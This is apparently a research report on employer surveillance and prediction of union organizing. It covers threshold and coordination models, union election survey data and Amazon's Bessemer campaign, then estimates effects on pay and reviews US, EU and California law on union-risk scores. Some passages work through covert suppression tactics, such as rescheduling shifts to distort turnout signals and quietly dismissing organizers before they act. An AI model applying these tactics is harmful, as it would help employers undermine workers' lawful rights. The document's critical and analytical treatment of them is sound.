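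Chance also affects how many people join in. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. So in just over half the crowds, at most one person riots. Chance could also explain why workers act together at one warehouse but not at another that is just as hot and has equally unhappy workers.

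The model's weakest assumption is that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, which is hardly true of a union drive that workers are keeping quiet. Granovetter relaxed it slightly by letting friends count for more than strangers. In his example, a man will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people there have joined. He knows 20 of them, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. To him it looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. In a strike, an employer could keep such a man out just by putting his 20 friends on a different shift, because he would then see 33 out of 80 people taking part, or 41 percent.

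The model also assumes that each new participant makes joining more attractive. This assumption fails for free riders, who stay at work once they think enough others will strike.

### Hidden discontent

People often hide how willing they are to act. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments for supporting it against the discomfort of hiding what they privately want. The rewards of supporting a side grow with the number of people on it. People ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person in a large society has almost none.

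A simple version shows where thresholds might come from. Let x be how much a person privately wants change, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people she expects to support it openly. If reputation and honesty matter equally to her, and each grows in a straight line, she speaks up when

S > 1 − x

A person at 0.9 waits for 10 percent of the others to speak up, and a person at 0.6 waits for 40 percent. When everyone is at 0.8, they all speak up if they expect more than 20 percent of the others to do so, and all stay silent if they expect fewer. A workplace could therefore be silent even if every worker in it was unhappy.

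Kuran's strongest example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his French visa expired. Lenin was just as wrong about Russia in early 1917, when he told listeners in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came.

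Hidden discontent would produce these errors, but they are weak evidence for it. The CIA may have done poor work, and many Iranians may have turned against the Shah during 1978. The model excludes the second possibility because it assumes that private views are fixed. That is its weakest assumption, particularly for a workplace, where a new manager or a repaired fan can change what people want.

In Kuran's account, the rulers knew as little as everyone else. An employer that estimates discontent from turnover, complaints and the wording of survey answers could know more about its workers' views than the workers know about one another's, and it would have little reason to tell them.

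### Protest as a signal

People learn how many others are unhappy partly by seeing who turns up to protest. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. In an informational cascade, people act on what they learn from the actions of those before them. She argues that the regime could not survive once the demonstrations had made public some of what individuals knew about it. After that the protests shrank, because they had less left to reveal. Opinion polls existed, but she thinks most East Germans did not know the results.

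A union meeting can reveal information in the same way. Suppose workers believe that either 20 percent or 60 percent of their colleagues want a union, and think the two equally likely. An organizer invites ten colleagues, chosen at random, to talk about it over lunch, and everyone who wants a union comes. If six come, a worker at the lunch should put the chance of the higher figure at 98 percent. Now suppose a manager quietly gives four of the six a lunchtime shift, so only two come. The same worker would put the chance at 3 percent. Without threatening anyone, the manager has led workers to believe that few of their colleagues want a union.

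This would work only if nobody noticed the schedule. If workers suspect that the manager arranged it, they will learn little about support from low turnout and may conclude that the company is worried. Lohmann acknowledges that in a more complex model, people could judge how repressive a regime is from their encounters with its police. For this report, that omission is the model's most serious gap, because people who detect surveillance will learn from it.

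### Deciding without seeing the others

Workers deciding on Sunday night whether to strike on Monday must choose before they can count the strikers. They face a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Suppose a strike wins if the share of workers who join is greater than θ, the strength of the firm. A worker who joins gains 1 if the strike wins, but loses p whether or not it wins, because of lost wages and the risk of dismissal. A worker who stays at work gains and loses nothing. Suppose also that θ is 0.5, p is 0.3, and everyone knows both numbers. The workers will all strike and win if each expects the others to strike, and will all stay at work if each expects the others to stay. The payoffs alone do not determine which will happen.

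Uncertainty about the firm's strength can settle the matter. Suppose each worker has her own slightly mistaken impression of θ and no other information, and strikes only if the firm looks weak enough. Consider a worker who is exactly undecided. She does not know how her impression ranks among her colleagues', so the share of them who see a weaker firm than she does, and will therefore strike, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If θ* is the strength of the strongest firm that a strike can beat, she puts the chance of winning at 1 − θ*. She is undecided only if that chance equals her cost, which gives

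θ* = 1 − p

With a cost of 0.3, strikes beat every firm weaker than 0.7. If workers come to believe that the employer can identify strikers in advance, and the cost rises to 0.5, strikes beat only firms weaker than 0.5. The firms in between escape, partly because each worker is more afraid and partly because she knows her colleagues are too. (This game gives the gain only to strikers, so it leaves out free riding.)

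*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) adds a regime that can spread propaganda which, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is. An uprising succeeds only if enough citizens take part, and they are unsure how much the regime can withstand. Edmond proves that the game still has only one equilibrium, which is a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

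An employer could bluff in a similar way about detection. A manager who hints that the company knows who has signed union cards makes signing seem riskier to workers, even if the company's software has identified nobody. Workers can allow for exaggeration, but they have to guess how much. The weakest assumption in models of this type is that people reason accurately about what everyone else has seen and will conclude from it, which is hard to do when they are worried about their jobs.

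### Models of preventive repression

Preventive repression is action by a government to stop opposition from forming. Rulers usually leave it to security agencies, whose interests may differ from theirs. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler and one such agency. The agency can enrich itself through "politics", using its influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", which brings it money without reducing the ruler's gains. In the model, the ruler and the agency both do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agency's only option. Opportunities for corruption weaken the agency's incentive to prevent threats.

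The argument is probably weakest where it cleanly separates politics from corruption. An officer who takes a bribe to ignore a dissident may later help bring down the ruler. But the basic difficulty of relying on agents is real, and employers had it too with their detective agencies. Software doesn't take bribes, though someone still has to act on its alerts.

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, ask what happens when technology helps both sides. A government chooses an effort r to stop an opposition group from organizing, while the group chooses an effort p to mobilize. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group early. G(p) is the chance that the group brings the government down if it is not stopped. The government therefore falls with probability

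(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

Better technology, t, makes effort cheaper for both.

The government represses more when it expects more opposition, but the group tries less when it expects more repression, since its work is more likely to be wasted. The group's response is a chilling effect, in which people give up an activity because they expect to be watched or punished. Better technology always increases repression, because it makes repression easier and because the government expects it to make organizing easier too. The group's effort can rise or fall.

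To illustrate, Dragu and Lupu set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with costs of r²/2t for the government and p²/2t for the group. Each side adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained, so r = tp and p = t(1 − r). Solving these gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), and the results look like this:

| Technology (t) | Chance the group is stopped early | Chance it wins if not stopped | Chance the government falls |
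|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Better technology at first makes the government more likely to fall. Past a turning point at t = 0.58, it makes the government safer. (Dragu and Lupu write that the group's effort also falls beyond this point, but by their formula it keeps rising until t reaches 1.)

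In the rows for 0.5 and 2, a group that manages to organize has the same 40 percent chance of winning, but the government's overall risk falls from 32 percent to 8. Someone who studied only groups that organized would wrongly conclude that technology had changed nothing. Studies of union elections have the same problem, since they miss drives that ended before a petition.

Repression increases even if technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble. If technology helps only the government, repression also increases, and the opposition makes less effort. Dragu and Lupu conclude that authoritarian governments will try to block tools that only make organizing easier and welcome those that only make control easier. They suggest a messaging app as a possible example of the first kind and facial recognition as a possible example of the second.

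The model's main result depends on the government having only one way to respond to a threat. The government either keeps all its power or loses all of it, and it cannot offer the opposition anything. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits employers least well, because they can raise pay. The model also leaves out the possibility that more repression angers people and makes them more willing to resist.

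### Suppress, concede or wait

An employer with early warning of an organizing drive has three main choices. It can suppress the drive by removing or separating the people behind it, concede something to the workers, or wait and see.

Suppose a union at the firm of 100 would win everyone a raise of $20 a day, costing the firm $2,000 a day, and let q be the chance that this happens if the employer does nothing. A raise of $5 a day now costs $500 and cuts that chance by four-fifths. Dismissing or transferring a few organizers halves it, at a cost that works out at $100 a day, including legal risk. The expected daily costs are then:

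| Chance of a union (q) | Wait | Concede | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $520 | $150 |
| 40% | $800 | $660 | $500 |
| 80% | $1,600 | $820 | $900 |

Waiting is cheapest at the low-risk site, suppression at the medium-risk site, and concession at the high-risk site. Suppression works less well than concession, but with these numbers it costs less whenever q is below two-thirds, because a raise goes to all 100 workers while suppression targets only a handful.

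If larger penalties raised the cost of suppression to $400 a day, suppression would not be the cheapest choice at any level of risk. The employer would wait at sites where q was below about 31 percent and concede at the rest.

The possibility of a union can raise pay even where no union forms, which economists call a threat effect. The threat works only if the employer believes that the workers could organize and that stopping them would be expensive. An employer that can remove the organizers cheaply has little reason to give everyone else a raise.

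Prediction changes which workers get a raise. Suppose suppression is too expensive and a company has ten sites like this one. At one site q is 60 percent and at the others it is 2 percent, but the company knows only the average, which is about 8 percent. A raise would cost $500 a day per site and save about $125, so the company raises pay nowhere. If an accurate score identifies the risky site, a raise there would save $960 a day, so the company grants it and the 100 workers there each gain $5 a day because of the forecast.

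Prediction can also reduce the number of workers who get raises. If the risk is 75 percent at five sites and 5 percent at five others, the average is 40 percent. A company that cannot tell the sites apart saves $640 for every $500 it spends on raises, so it raises pay at all ten. Once it can tell them apart, it raises pay only at the five high-risk sites, and 500 workers at the others miss a raise they would have received. Prediction directs concessions to the sites with the highest risk, but the total paid in raises may go up or down.

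An employer trying to suppress collective action also has to decide whom to target. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a summary of a model of authoritarian rule, describes civilians who can be identified as disliking the government before they have coordinated with anyone, for instance because they criticize officials on social media. Software would find the equivalent workers first. They may be the wrong targets for the employer, because a worker who complains loudly online may have a high threshold for striking, while the one with a threshold of 1 may never have posted anything.

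Concessions can distort the score as well, because workers who learn that complaints bring better pay have reason to exaggerate them.

Waiting makes sense at most sites, since most will never have an organizing drive. But by the time a drive is certain, it may be too late for the employer to stop it with a small fix, such as repairing a few fans.

### When suppression provokes action

Visible punishment can make people more willing to act. In the example of workers with thresholds from 0 to 99, if the employer dismisses the worker with threshold 1 and nothing else changes, only one person strikes. If the dismissal makes each of the others angry enough to act with one fewer colleague than before, their thresholds run from 0 to 98, and all 99 strike. If it frightens each of them into needing one more colleague, nobody strikes.

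Which of these happens depends partly on what the remaining workers think the dismissal was for. If a popular colleague with a good record loses her job the day after a union meeting, most of them will guess the reason. That is presumably why the Pinkerton agency advised its clients on how to dismiss organizers without drawing attention to its spy. Prediction would make concealment easier, because if the company dismisses a worker before she has spoken to anyone about a union, she has no followers to be angry and may not suspect the reason herself.

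However, punishment deters other people only if they notice it. An employer that wants to frighten the whole workforce has to let people know it is watching, which risks angering them. Dragu and Lupu point out that authoritarian governments hide much of their digital surveillance but post soldiers where everyone can see them. The backlash objection therefore applies much more strongly to open threats than to quiet transfers or a small raise.

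### What a watcher loses when people go quiet

Frightened people hide what they think, so a ruler who represses heavily may not know how much support he has. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile repressively for 15 years when he held a referendum in 1988 on extending his rule. He was confident he would win, but he lost.

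They think technology may help rulers learn people's views while preventing collective action. Listening to everyone's landline calls would have been too expensive, but a government can search and filter online messages cheaply. It can then allow complaints and censor only what might bring people together. In their reading, the Chinese government does roughly this. A company could try something similar with a complaints board that lets workers write to management but not to one another.

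An employer also has information that does not depend on workers answering surveys honestly, such as records of resignations, injuries and sick days. These records can show that workers at a site are unhappy, but they are much less useful for finding out whether anyone there would be willing to act second. In Granovetter's crowd, one person willing to act second made the difference between one rioter and a hundred.

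## What is known about the effect of surveillance on union drives and pay?

Researchers know much more about how often employers watch union drives than about how many drives fail as a result. Most of the figures come from Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University who has studied employers' campaigns against unions since the 1980s.

### What union organizers report

*No Holds Barred* (Bronfenbrenner, 2009) used a random sample of 1,004 union elections held between 1999 and 2003, all with at least 50 eligible voters. Lead union organizers in 562 of them reported what the employer had done during the drive, and Bronfenbrenner compared their answers with who won. Her *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor* (2022) gave preliminary results for 286 elections held between 2016 and mid-2021.

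| What the employer did | Share of elections, 1999–2003 | Union win rate with it / without it | Share of elections, 2016–2021 | Union win rate with it / without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any surveillance | 14% | 58% / 48% | 32% | 59% / 73% |
| Electronic surveillance | 11% | 57% / 49% | 11% | 61% / 69% |
| Tried to infiltrate the organizing committee | 28% | 44% / 51% | 16% | 38% / 75% |
| Dismissed union activists | 34% | 49% / 50% | 14% | 54% / 71% |
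| Gave unscheduled raises | 18% | 49% / 50% | 16% | 53% / 72% |

The often-quoted rise in surveillance, from 14 to 32 percent of elections, covers surveillance of every kind, although Frerick and colleagues, among others, describe it as electronic. The figure for electronic surveillance was 11 percent in both periods. However, the later survey listed cameras (18 percent) and social media (13 percent) separately, so the two 11 percent figures may not cover the same things.

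In the earlier elections, the union win rate was ten percentage points higher where the employer had used surveillance. That gap could easily be due to chance, because only about 80 of the 562 elections involved surveillance. In the later elections, the win rate was 14 points lower where the employer had used it. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, though the margin of error is still about 12 points either way.

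Employers choose where to use surveillance, so neither gap measures its effect. Bronfenbrenner thinks they save their most aggressive tactics for drives that the union has a good chance of winning. Suppose they use surveillance only on drives that unions would otherwise win 70 percent of the time, and it lowers the union's chance of winning by 10 points. Unions would then win 60 percent of the drives with surveillance. If they won 50 percent of the rest, the result would almost exactly match the pattern of 1999–2003. Surveillance could therefore have been hurting unions even though they won more often where employers used it.

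The later figures may be biased in the opposite direction. In 13 percent of those elections the employer did not campaign, and unions won 90 percent of them. Excluding these elections narrows the gap only from 14 points to 12, but the remaining employers also differed in how hard they fought. Employers that watched their workers probably also hired consultants and held compulsory meetings, and unions did worse where employers used either tactic. The published tables do not separate these tactics.

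Like other election data, both surveys also miss the drives that ended before a vote. Suppose that without surveillance, 60 of 100 drives would reach a vote and 36 would win. If surveillance ended 30 of those 60 early, mostly the weaker ones, perhaps 21 of the other 30 would win. The win rate would rise from 60 to 70 percent, but there would be 15 fewer new unions.

Of the methods in the table, infiltration has the largest gap in union win rates. Between 2016 and 2021, unions won 38 percent of the elections in which the employer had tried to place an informant on the organizing committee, and 75 percent of the others. That difference is too large to be chance, even though employers tried this in only about 46 elections. Unlike a camera, an informant can learn who is wavering and argue for bad decisions. But employers may also find it easier to recruit an informant where support for the union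 is already weak.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Truth About Improper Firings and Union Intimidation* rejects surveys of union organizers as biased, and an organizer who lost does have a reason to blame the employer. Bronfenbrenner replies that labor board decisions and campaign documents have repeatedly confirmed what organizers told her, and that employers would not admit to breaking the law. She would have preferred to ask the workers, but thought they would be too afraid of their employers to answer freely and that a university ethics board probably wouldn't approve it.

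### Dismissing activists

Dismissals are better documented than surveillance because a union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. Even so, in a comparison by the Economic Policy Institute, estimates of the share of elections in which employers dismiss activists range from 9.8 to 34 percent, depending on the years, the size of the workplaces and what counts as a firing.

Two estimates in that comparison come from Bronfenbrenner's sample for 1999–2003. Organizers reported dismissals in 34 percent of elections, but the labor board's files contained charges in only 17 percent. Some organizers may have exaggerated, but unions also have good reasons not to file, because a charge can delay a vote they expect to win and the remedies are weak. The true figure is probably between the two.

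In Bronfenbrenner's surveys, the share of elections with dismissals fell from 34 to 14 percent while surveillance more than doubled. She attributes the fall to unions moving toward employers who resist less, such as museums and other nonprofits, so it doesn't show that surveillance helps employers remove people more quietly. Firing charges have not fallen similarly in recent years. The Economic Policy Institute found them in 10 to 20 percent of elections in 2016–2017 and in 14 to 24 percent in 2020–2022. These charges are allegations, and many never lead to a ruling.

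An activist's own risk of being fired is even less certain. In 2007, John Schmitt and Ben Zipperer of the Center for Economic and Policy Research estimated that nearly one in five activists can expect to lose their jobs in a union drive. The law firm Littler criticizes this estimate, saying such figures rest on arbitrary assumptions or biased data. Its criticism of the assumptions is fair, because nobody counts activists. If employers fire 2 percent of union supporters, and fire only activists, an activist's risk is one in five when activists make up 10 percent of supporters, but one in ten when they make up 20 percent.

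Employers that fired activists fired few of them, an average of 2.6 in the earlier survey and 3.7 in the later one. In the firm of 100, that would still be most of the four or five people who start a drive. Yet in 1999–2003 unions won about as often after dismissals as without them. (The 2022 testimony gives different win rates for that period, 54 percent with dismissals and 47 percent without, but these show no harm to unions either.) In 2016–2021 the win rate was 17 percentage points lower after dismissals. Both comparisons have the same weakness as those for surveillance, and they leave out the drives that ended with the dismissals.

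### Monitoring and fear

Surveillance may also have a chilling effect on workers who are not fired. Frerick and colleagues write that monitoring "inevitably discourages" workers from talking to each other more than their jobs require. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

The best survey of monitored workers is Hertel-Fernandez (2024), *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, which questioned 1,273 US workers in July 2024. He asked monitored workers what they thought the technology was for, but not how it affected union drives or pay. Forty-two percent said it protected health and safety, 31 percent said it was for discipline, and 18 percent said it was meant to discourage workers from discussing problems at work.

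Hertel-Fernandez found that 53 percent of workers whose productivity was monitored all the time felt anxious at work, against 41 percent of those who were never monitored. The differences were much larger when he compared workers by what they thought monitoring was for. Of those who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to stop workers from raising problems, 67 percent said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, against 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The pattern remained after he adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces. But a harsh manager could cause both the fast pace and the suspicion, and workers can be wrong about why they are being watched. Hertel-Fernandez left the effect on collective action to later research.

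Anxious workers might avoid a union or look for one. In the same survey, 85 percent of unionized workers reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of the rest. In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) says it is unclear whether employers monitor union members more or whether union members notice monitoring more, partly because some union contracts require employers to disclose it. He also cites a 2025 survey of 18,429 adults in which 42 percent of employees reported at least a little electronic monitoring of their performance and 17 percent were not sure. Workers who do not know they are monitored will not be frightened by it, but their employer can still use what it learns.

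Workers who stop discussing a union at work may be organizing elsewhere. *Testimony of Sara Steffens* quotes a school bus driver who says managers use the cameras on the buses to read drivers' text messages during breaks. A driver who believes this is unlikely to text a colleague about a union from her seat, but she may well call him that evening. A study that counted only conversations at work would miss that call and overstate how much surveillance discourages organizing.

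### Amazon in Alabama

For *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), Teke Wiggin, a researcher at Northwestern University, interviewed dozens of workers and obtained labor board records about Amazon's campaign against a union drive at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Boguslaw (2025) reported in The American Prospect that Wiggin found Amazon had fought the union with software it already used to run the warehouse.

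Amazon sent anti-union messages to workers' scanning devices and to the phone app they needed for shifts and pay records. It also used the devices to ask questions that workers believed were meant to identify union supporters. At compulsory meetings, staff scanned workers to bring up their productivity and disciplinary records. The company monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and for plans to strike or protest.

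Amazon also made the work easier during the campaign. It enforced its automated quotas less strictly, stopped firing people automatically for missing them, and sent in human resources managers to deal with complaints. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". A company can make or withdraw such a concession at every workstation within a day, whereas a pay raise is hard to take back. Boguslaw points out that Amazon could tighten the rules again after the vote, but does not say whether it did.

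The union lost the 2021 Bessemer vote by 1,798 to 738, among 5,867 eligible workers. The loss doesn't prove that the system is "highly effective", as Boguslaw claims it does, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the software. The labor board later ordered a new election because it thought Amazon's conduct might have affected the result, but that conduct included much besides surveillance. A year after the Bessemer vote, Amazon workers on Staten Island voted for a union, although the company had much the same technology. Wiggin's research is good evidence of what an employer can do with its software and of how workers experienced it.

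### Isolation in robotic warehouses

Automation may make organizing harder even when nobody intends it to. For *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers at Amazon's British warehouses and visited two sites. Fairwork is a research project that assesses working conditions. In the older warehouses, workers walked the aisles to collect goods, sometimes 15 kilometers or more a day, and met colleagues on the way. In the robotic warehouses, machines bring the shelves to a worker who stands at a fixed station for most of a ten-hour shift. One worker described the station as "a kind of cage" with nobody on either side.

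Pausing to talk is also risky, because the system records every gap between scans, and workers said that too much idle time could lead to a warning. A workplace with fewer private conversations should be harder to organize. 404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds* presents this as an established result, but Ustek Spilda and colleagues are more careful. They write that Amazon workers lacked representation before the robots arrived, and that isolation has made this worse. They did not compare union membership at robotic and older sites, which would have been the obvious way to test the effect.

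However, several of the workers they interviewed said they had joined the GMB union because they thought managers used the disciplinary system arbitrarily and hoped that membership would protect them. Close monitoring also did not prevent Amazon workers at several sites from stopping work together in August 2022 over a raise of about 50 pence an hour. Union membership then grew sharply, particularly in Coventry. Amazon raised its minimum starting pay three times in the next 20 months, from £10.50 an hour to £12.30, though inflation was high and the company might have done so anyway.

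### What could happen to pay

No published study appears to have measured how surveillance of organizing affects pay, so any estimate has to combine several uncertain numbers. One is the union wage premium, which is how much more union members earn than similar nonunion workers. Economists who compare workers with similar education, experience and jobs usually find a premium of roughly 10 to 15 percent, or about $117 to $176 a week on the nonunion median of $1,174. The raw gap between the median union and nonunion worker is larger, at $230 a week, because it doesn't account for these factors.

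If surveillance caused the whole 14-point gap in the later survey, unions would win 14 fewer elections in 100 drives with surveillance. According to Bronfenbrenner, about two-thirds of winning unions get a first contract within three years, so workers would get about nine fewer first contracts. Averaged over all 100 workplaces, the lost pay would be about 1 percent, or $11 to $16 a week for each worker.

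Even this may be too high for drives that reach a vote. *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (DiNardo and Lee, 2004) compared workplaces where a union barely won with workplaces where it barely lost, which should be alike in most other ways, and found almost no difference in wages afterwards. But a union that barely wins has little bargaining power, so the result may not hold for stronger unions. *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2022) extended the method to elections with larger margins, using votes from 1981 to 2005. It found that unionization reduced employment and made workplaces more likely to close, especially in manufacturing. If so, when an employer defeats a drive, some workers keep jobs they would have lost, while others earn less than they would have with a union.

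The threat effect could matter more, because it reaches people who never take part in a drive. *Union Decline Lowers Wages of Nonunion Workers* (2016), by Jake Rosenfeld, Patrick Denice and Jennifer Laird, compared pay across industries and regions where union membership had declined by different amounts. It estimated that nonunion men in the private sector would have earned about 5 percent more in 2013, and nonunion women 2 to 3 percent more, if membership had stayed at its 1979 level. The estimate also includes other effects of unions on nonunion pay, such as setting a standard that other employers follow. Imports or new machinery may also have reduced both membership and wages in the same places.

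If the remaining threat of unionization raises nonunion pay by 2 percent, it adds about $23 a week to the median worker's pay. If employers used prediction to stop paying this extra amount at low-risk sites, and the effect shrank by a quarter, the median worker would lose about $6 a week, or $300 a year. She would probably never notice, but across 100 million workers the loss would total $30 billion a year. Both the 2 percent and the quarter are guesses, and prediction could also raise pay at sites where it shows a high risk.

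Bronfenbrenner's surveys provide a little direct evidence on raises that employers grant during a drive. Employers gave unscheduled raises in 30 percent of the elections she studied in 1986–87, 18 percent in 1999–2003 and 16 percent in 2016–2021. They may have become less willing to buy workers off, or they may now give raises before anyone petitions for a vote, which her surveys would not capture.

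### How to measure the effect of prediction

Researchers have studied how often organizers notice surveillance, how monitored workers feel, and how some of those workers experience isolation. The claim that surveillance leads to fewer unions and lower pay is an inference, and none of these studies isolates the effect of a risk score.

The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a company with 1,000 sites calculated a forecast score for every site but showed the scores to managers at only 500, chosen at random. All 1,000 sites would have the same cameras and consultants, so any later difference between the two groups in pay, dismissals or organizing would come from showing managers the scores. Researchers would have to follow every site, including those where nothing seemed to happen, because they would be looking for drives that never started. No company is likely to agree, and an ethics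 board might object to an experiment that could interfere with workers' legal rights.

Amazon's tiers offer a more realistic way to measure the effect. Tier 2 ends at a score of 300, but sites at 299 and 301 face almost the same risk. If head office treats them differently because of the tier, a researcher could compare what happens at sites just below and just above the cutoff over the next year or two. She would need to check that managers were not manipulating their scores to cross the cutoff. She could not rely on managers' reports of organizing, since the rating may inflate them.

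Sample size would be a serious problem. If one site in ten would normally see a drive, and Amazon's response halved that, the researcher would need about 430 sites on each side of the line to have a good chance of detecting the drop. To get that many, she would have to combine scores from several years, and perhaps from several companies. An effect on pay would be easier to find, because every site has a payroll.

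A court or labor board could order a company to hand over its scores and payroll. The earliest signs of organizing, such as a worker's first call to a union, are in the unions' files, which they have good reason to keep secret.

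## Do current laws cover the prediction of organizing?

Suppose a company with 1,000 sites and 100,000 employees builds a union-risk score from data it already holds lawfully: turnover, injuries, sick days, posts on its own complaints board, and each site's distance from a union office. It plants no spies, adds no cameras and tells nobody about the score. At first it scores only the sites. A year later it uses the same data to score each employee.

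Most of the laws that might apply deal with what a company does once it has a prediction. The European Union clearly bans the prediction itself, but only for people who work through digital platforms.

| Law | Score for a site | Score for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| US federal labor law | Probably legal | Probably legal to make, illegal to use for punishing workers |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Probably legal | Probably legal to make, illegal to use for punishing workers |
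| EU platform work directive | Banned if made from personal data | Banned |
| EU data protection law | Restricted | Heavily restricted, possibly banned |
| British law | Restricted by data protection law | Heavily restricted; blacklisting rules may apply from 2027 |

### US federal labor law

The NLRB judges surveillance mainly by whether an employer did something out of the ordinary to watch union activity, or led workers to believe it was watching. A company that calculates a secret score from its personnel records has arguably done neither, and most of its sites have no union activity to watch.

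The company can also act on a site score in many ways without breaking the law. It can send consultants to argue against a union, replace a bad manager or fix the fans. Raising pay is riskier. In *NLRB v. Exchange Parts Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not grant benefits shortly before a union election to influence the vote. But an employer that raises pay before anyone has mentioned a union is in a much stronger legal position. A forecast can therefore give the company time to raise pay legally, when the same raise might be illegal six months later.

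The way an employer gathers its data can still be illegal. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022) sets out the main precedents. Abruzzo was then the NLRB's general counsel, the official who decides which cases to bring. An employer breaks the law if it reviews break-room footage to see who is handing out union literature, or deliberately monitors the Facebook posts of union supporters. A score that used either kind of data would rely on illegal surveillance, but one built from turnover and sick days would not.

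Scores for individual workers are harder to defend, though no precedent clearly forbids employers from calculating them. Abruzzo wrote that employers may not coercively question workers with personality tests designed to measure their "propensity to seek union representation". The cases she cited for this are less specific. One concerned an employer that asked a job applicant about union membership, and the other concerned employers that force workers to show openly whether they support a union. Both involve employers confronting workers directly, whereas software can estimate workers' views from old records without any questioning.

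She also wrote that an employer, and possibly its software supplier, may break the law if an algorithm used for hiring or discipline bases its decisions on protected activity. This could matter for the complaints board, because workers who complain together about the heat may already be engaged in protected concerted activity, even if none of them has thought of a union. If the company disciplined them because their posts raised their scores, it would be punishing that activity.

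The closest precedent for prediction is *Parexel International* (2011), which Abruzzo cited in a footnote. The company had fired a nurse who suspected that it unfairly paid some of her colleagues more. The Board called the firing a "preemptive strike" to stop her from discussing pay with other employees, and found it illegal whether or not she had already done so. By the same reasoning, a company cannot legally fire a worker because its software predicts that she will organize.

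Proving that a worker was fired on a forecast would be very difficult. In an ordinary retaliation case, the general counsel shows that the worker was organizing, that her manager knew, and that she was fired for it. A worker fired on a forecast may not have organized anything, so the best evidence is a score she doesn't know about, and she has six months to file a charge.

### The general counsel's memo and its withdrawal

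Abruzzo wanted the Board to adopt a new test for electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. The Board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. The employer could then try to show that the practices met a legitimate business need that nothing less harmful to workers' rights would meet. If it succeeded, the Board would weigh that need against those rights. Even if the need outweighed the rights, the employer would have to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy.

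The site score might have passed the first stage, because a secret calculation does not deter workers who are unaware of it. But Abruzzo also wanted to stop employers from preventing organizing before it begins, and she relied on workers' right to keep their union activity confidential, which an employer can violate without frightening anyone. If the case had gone further, the company would have had trouble explaining why it needed to consider the distance to a union office when looking for unhappy workers, and even more trouble justifying a score for each worker.

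Abruzzo's proposed test never took effect. A general counsel uses memos to tell the agency's regional offices which arguments to pursue, but only the Board or a court can change the law, and the Board had not adopted the test when William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew her memo. NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* dates the withdrawal to February 14, 2025. Cowen withdrew the memo along with many others because the agency had too many cases. NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* quotes him as warning that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". The older precedents that Abruzzo had cited did not depend on her memo.

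The backlog has since shrunk. Crystal Carey, who became general counsel in January 2026, reports cutting open cases by more than half, according to *Watch This Space* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the priorities she announced on August 26. The firm does not list electronic monitoring among the issues. Carey wants the Board to overrule more than a dozen decisions, including *Stericycle*, under which a workplace rule can be presumed illegal if it tends to discourage an economically dependent worker from using her rights.

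If *Stericycle* were overruled, a later general counsel would find it harder to revive Abruzzo's surveillance test, which relied on similar reasoning. The decisions on Carey's list remain binding until the Board overrules them. By tradition, that takes three votes, which became possible when James Macy joined the Board in August. Workers cannot take a new theory to the Board themselves, because only the general counsel can bring a case.

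### What California enacted in 2026

California came closer than the federal government to banning predictions of organizing. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the new worker protections as the first of their kind in the country. None of the three laws clearly forbids employers from predicting organizing, although earlier versions of SB 947 and AB 1883 went much further.

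SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to use an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". The most natural reading of "and" is that an employer may predict who will organize as long as it does not then act against them.

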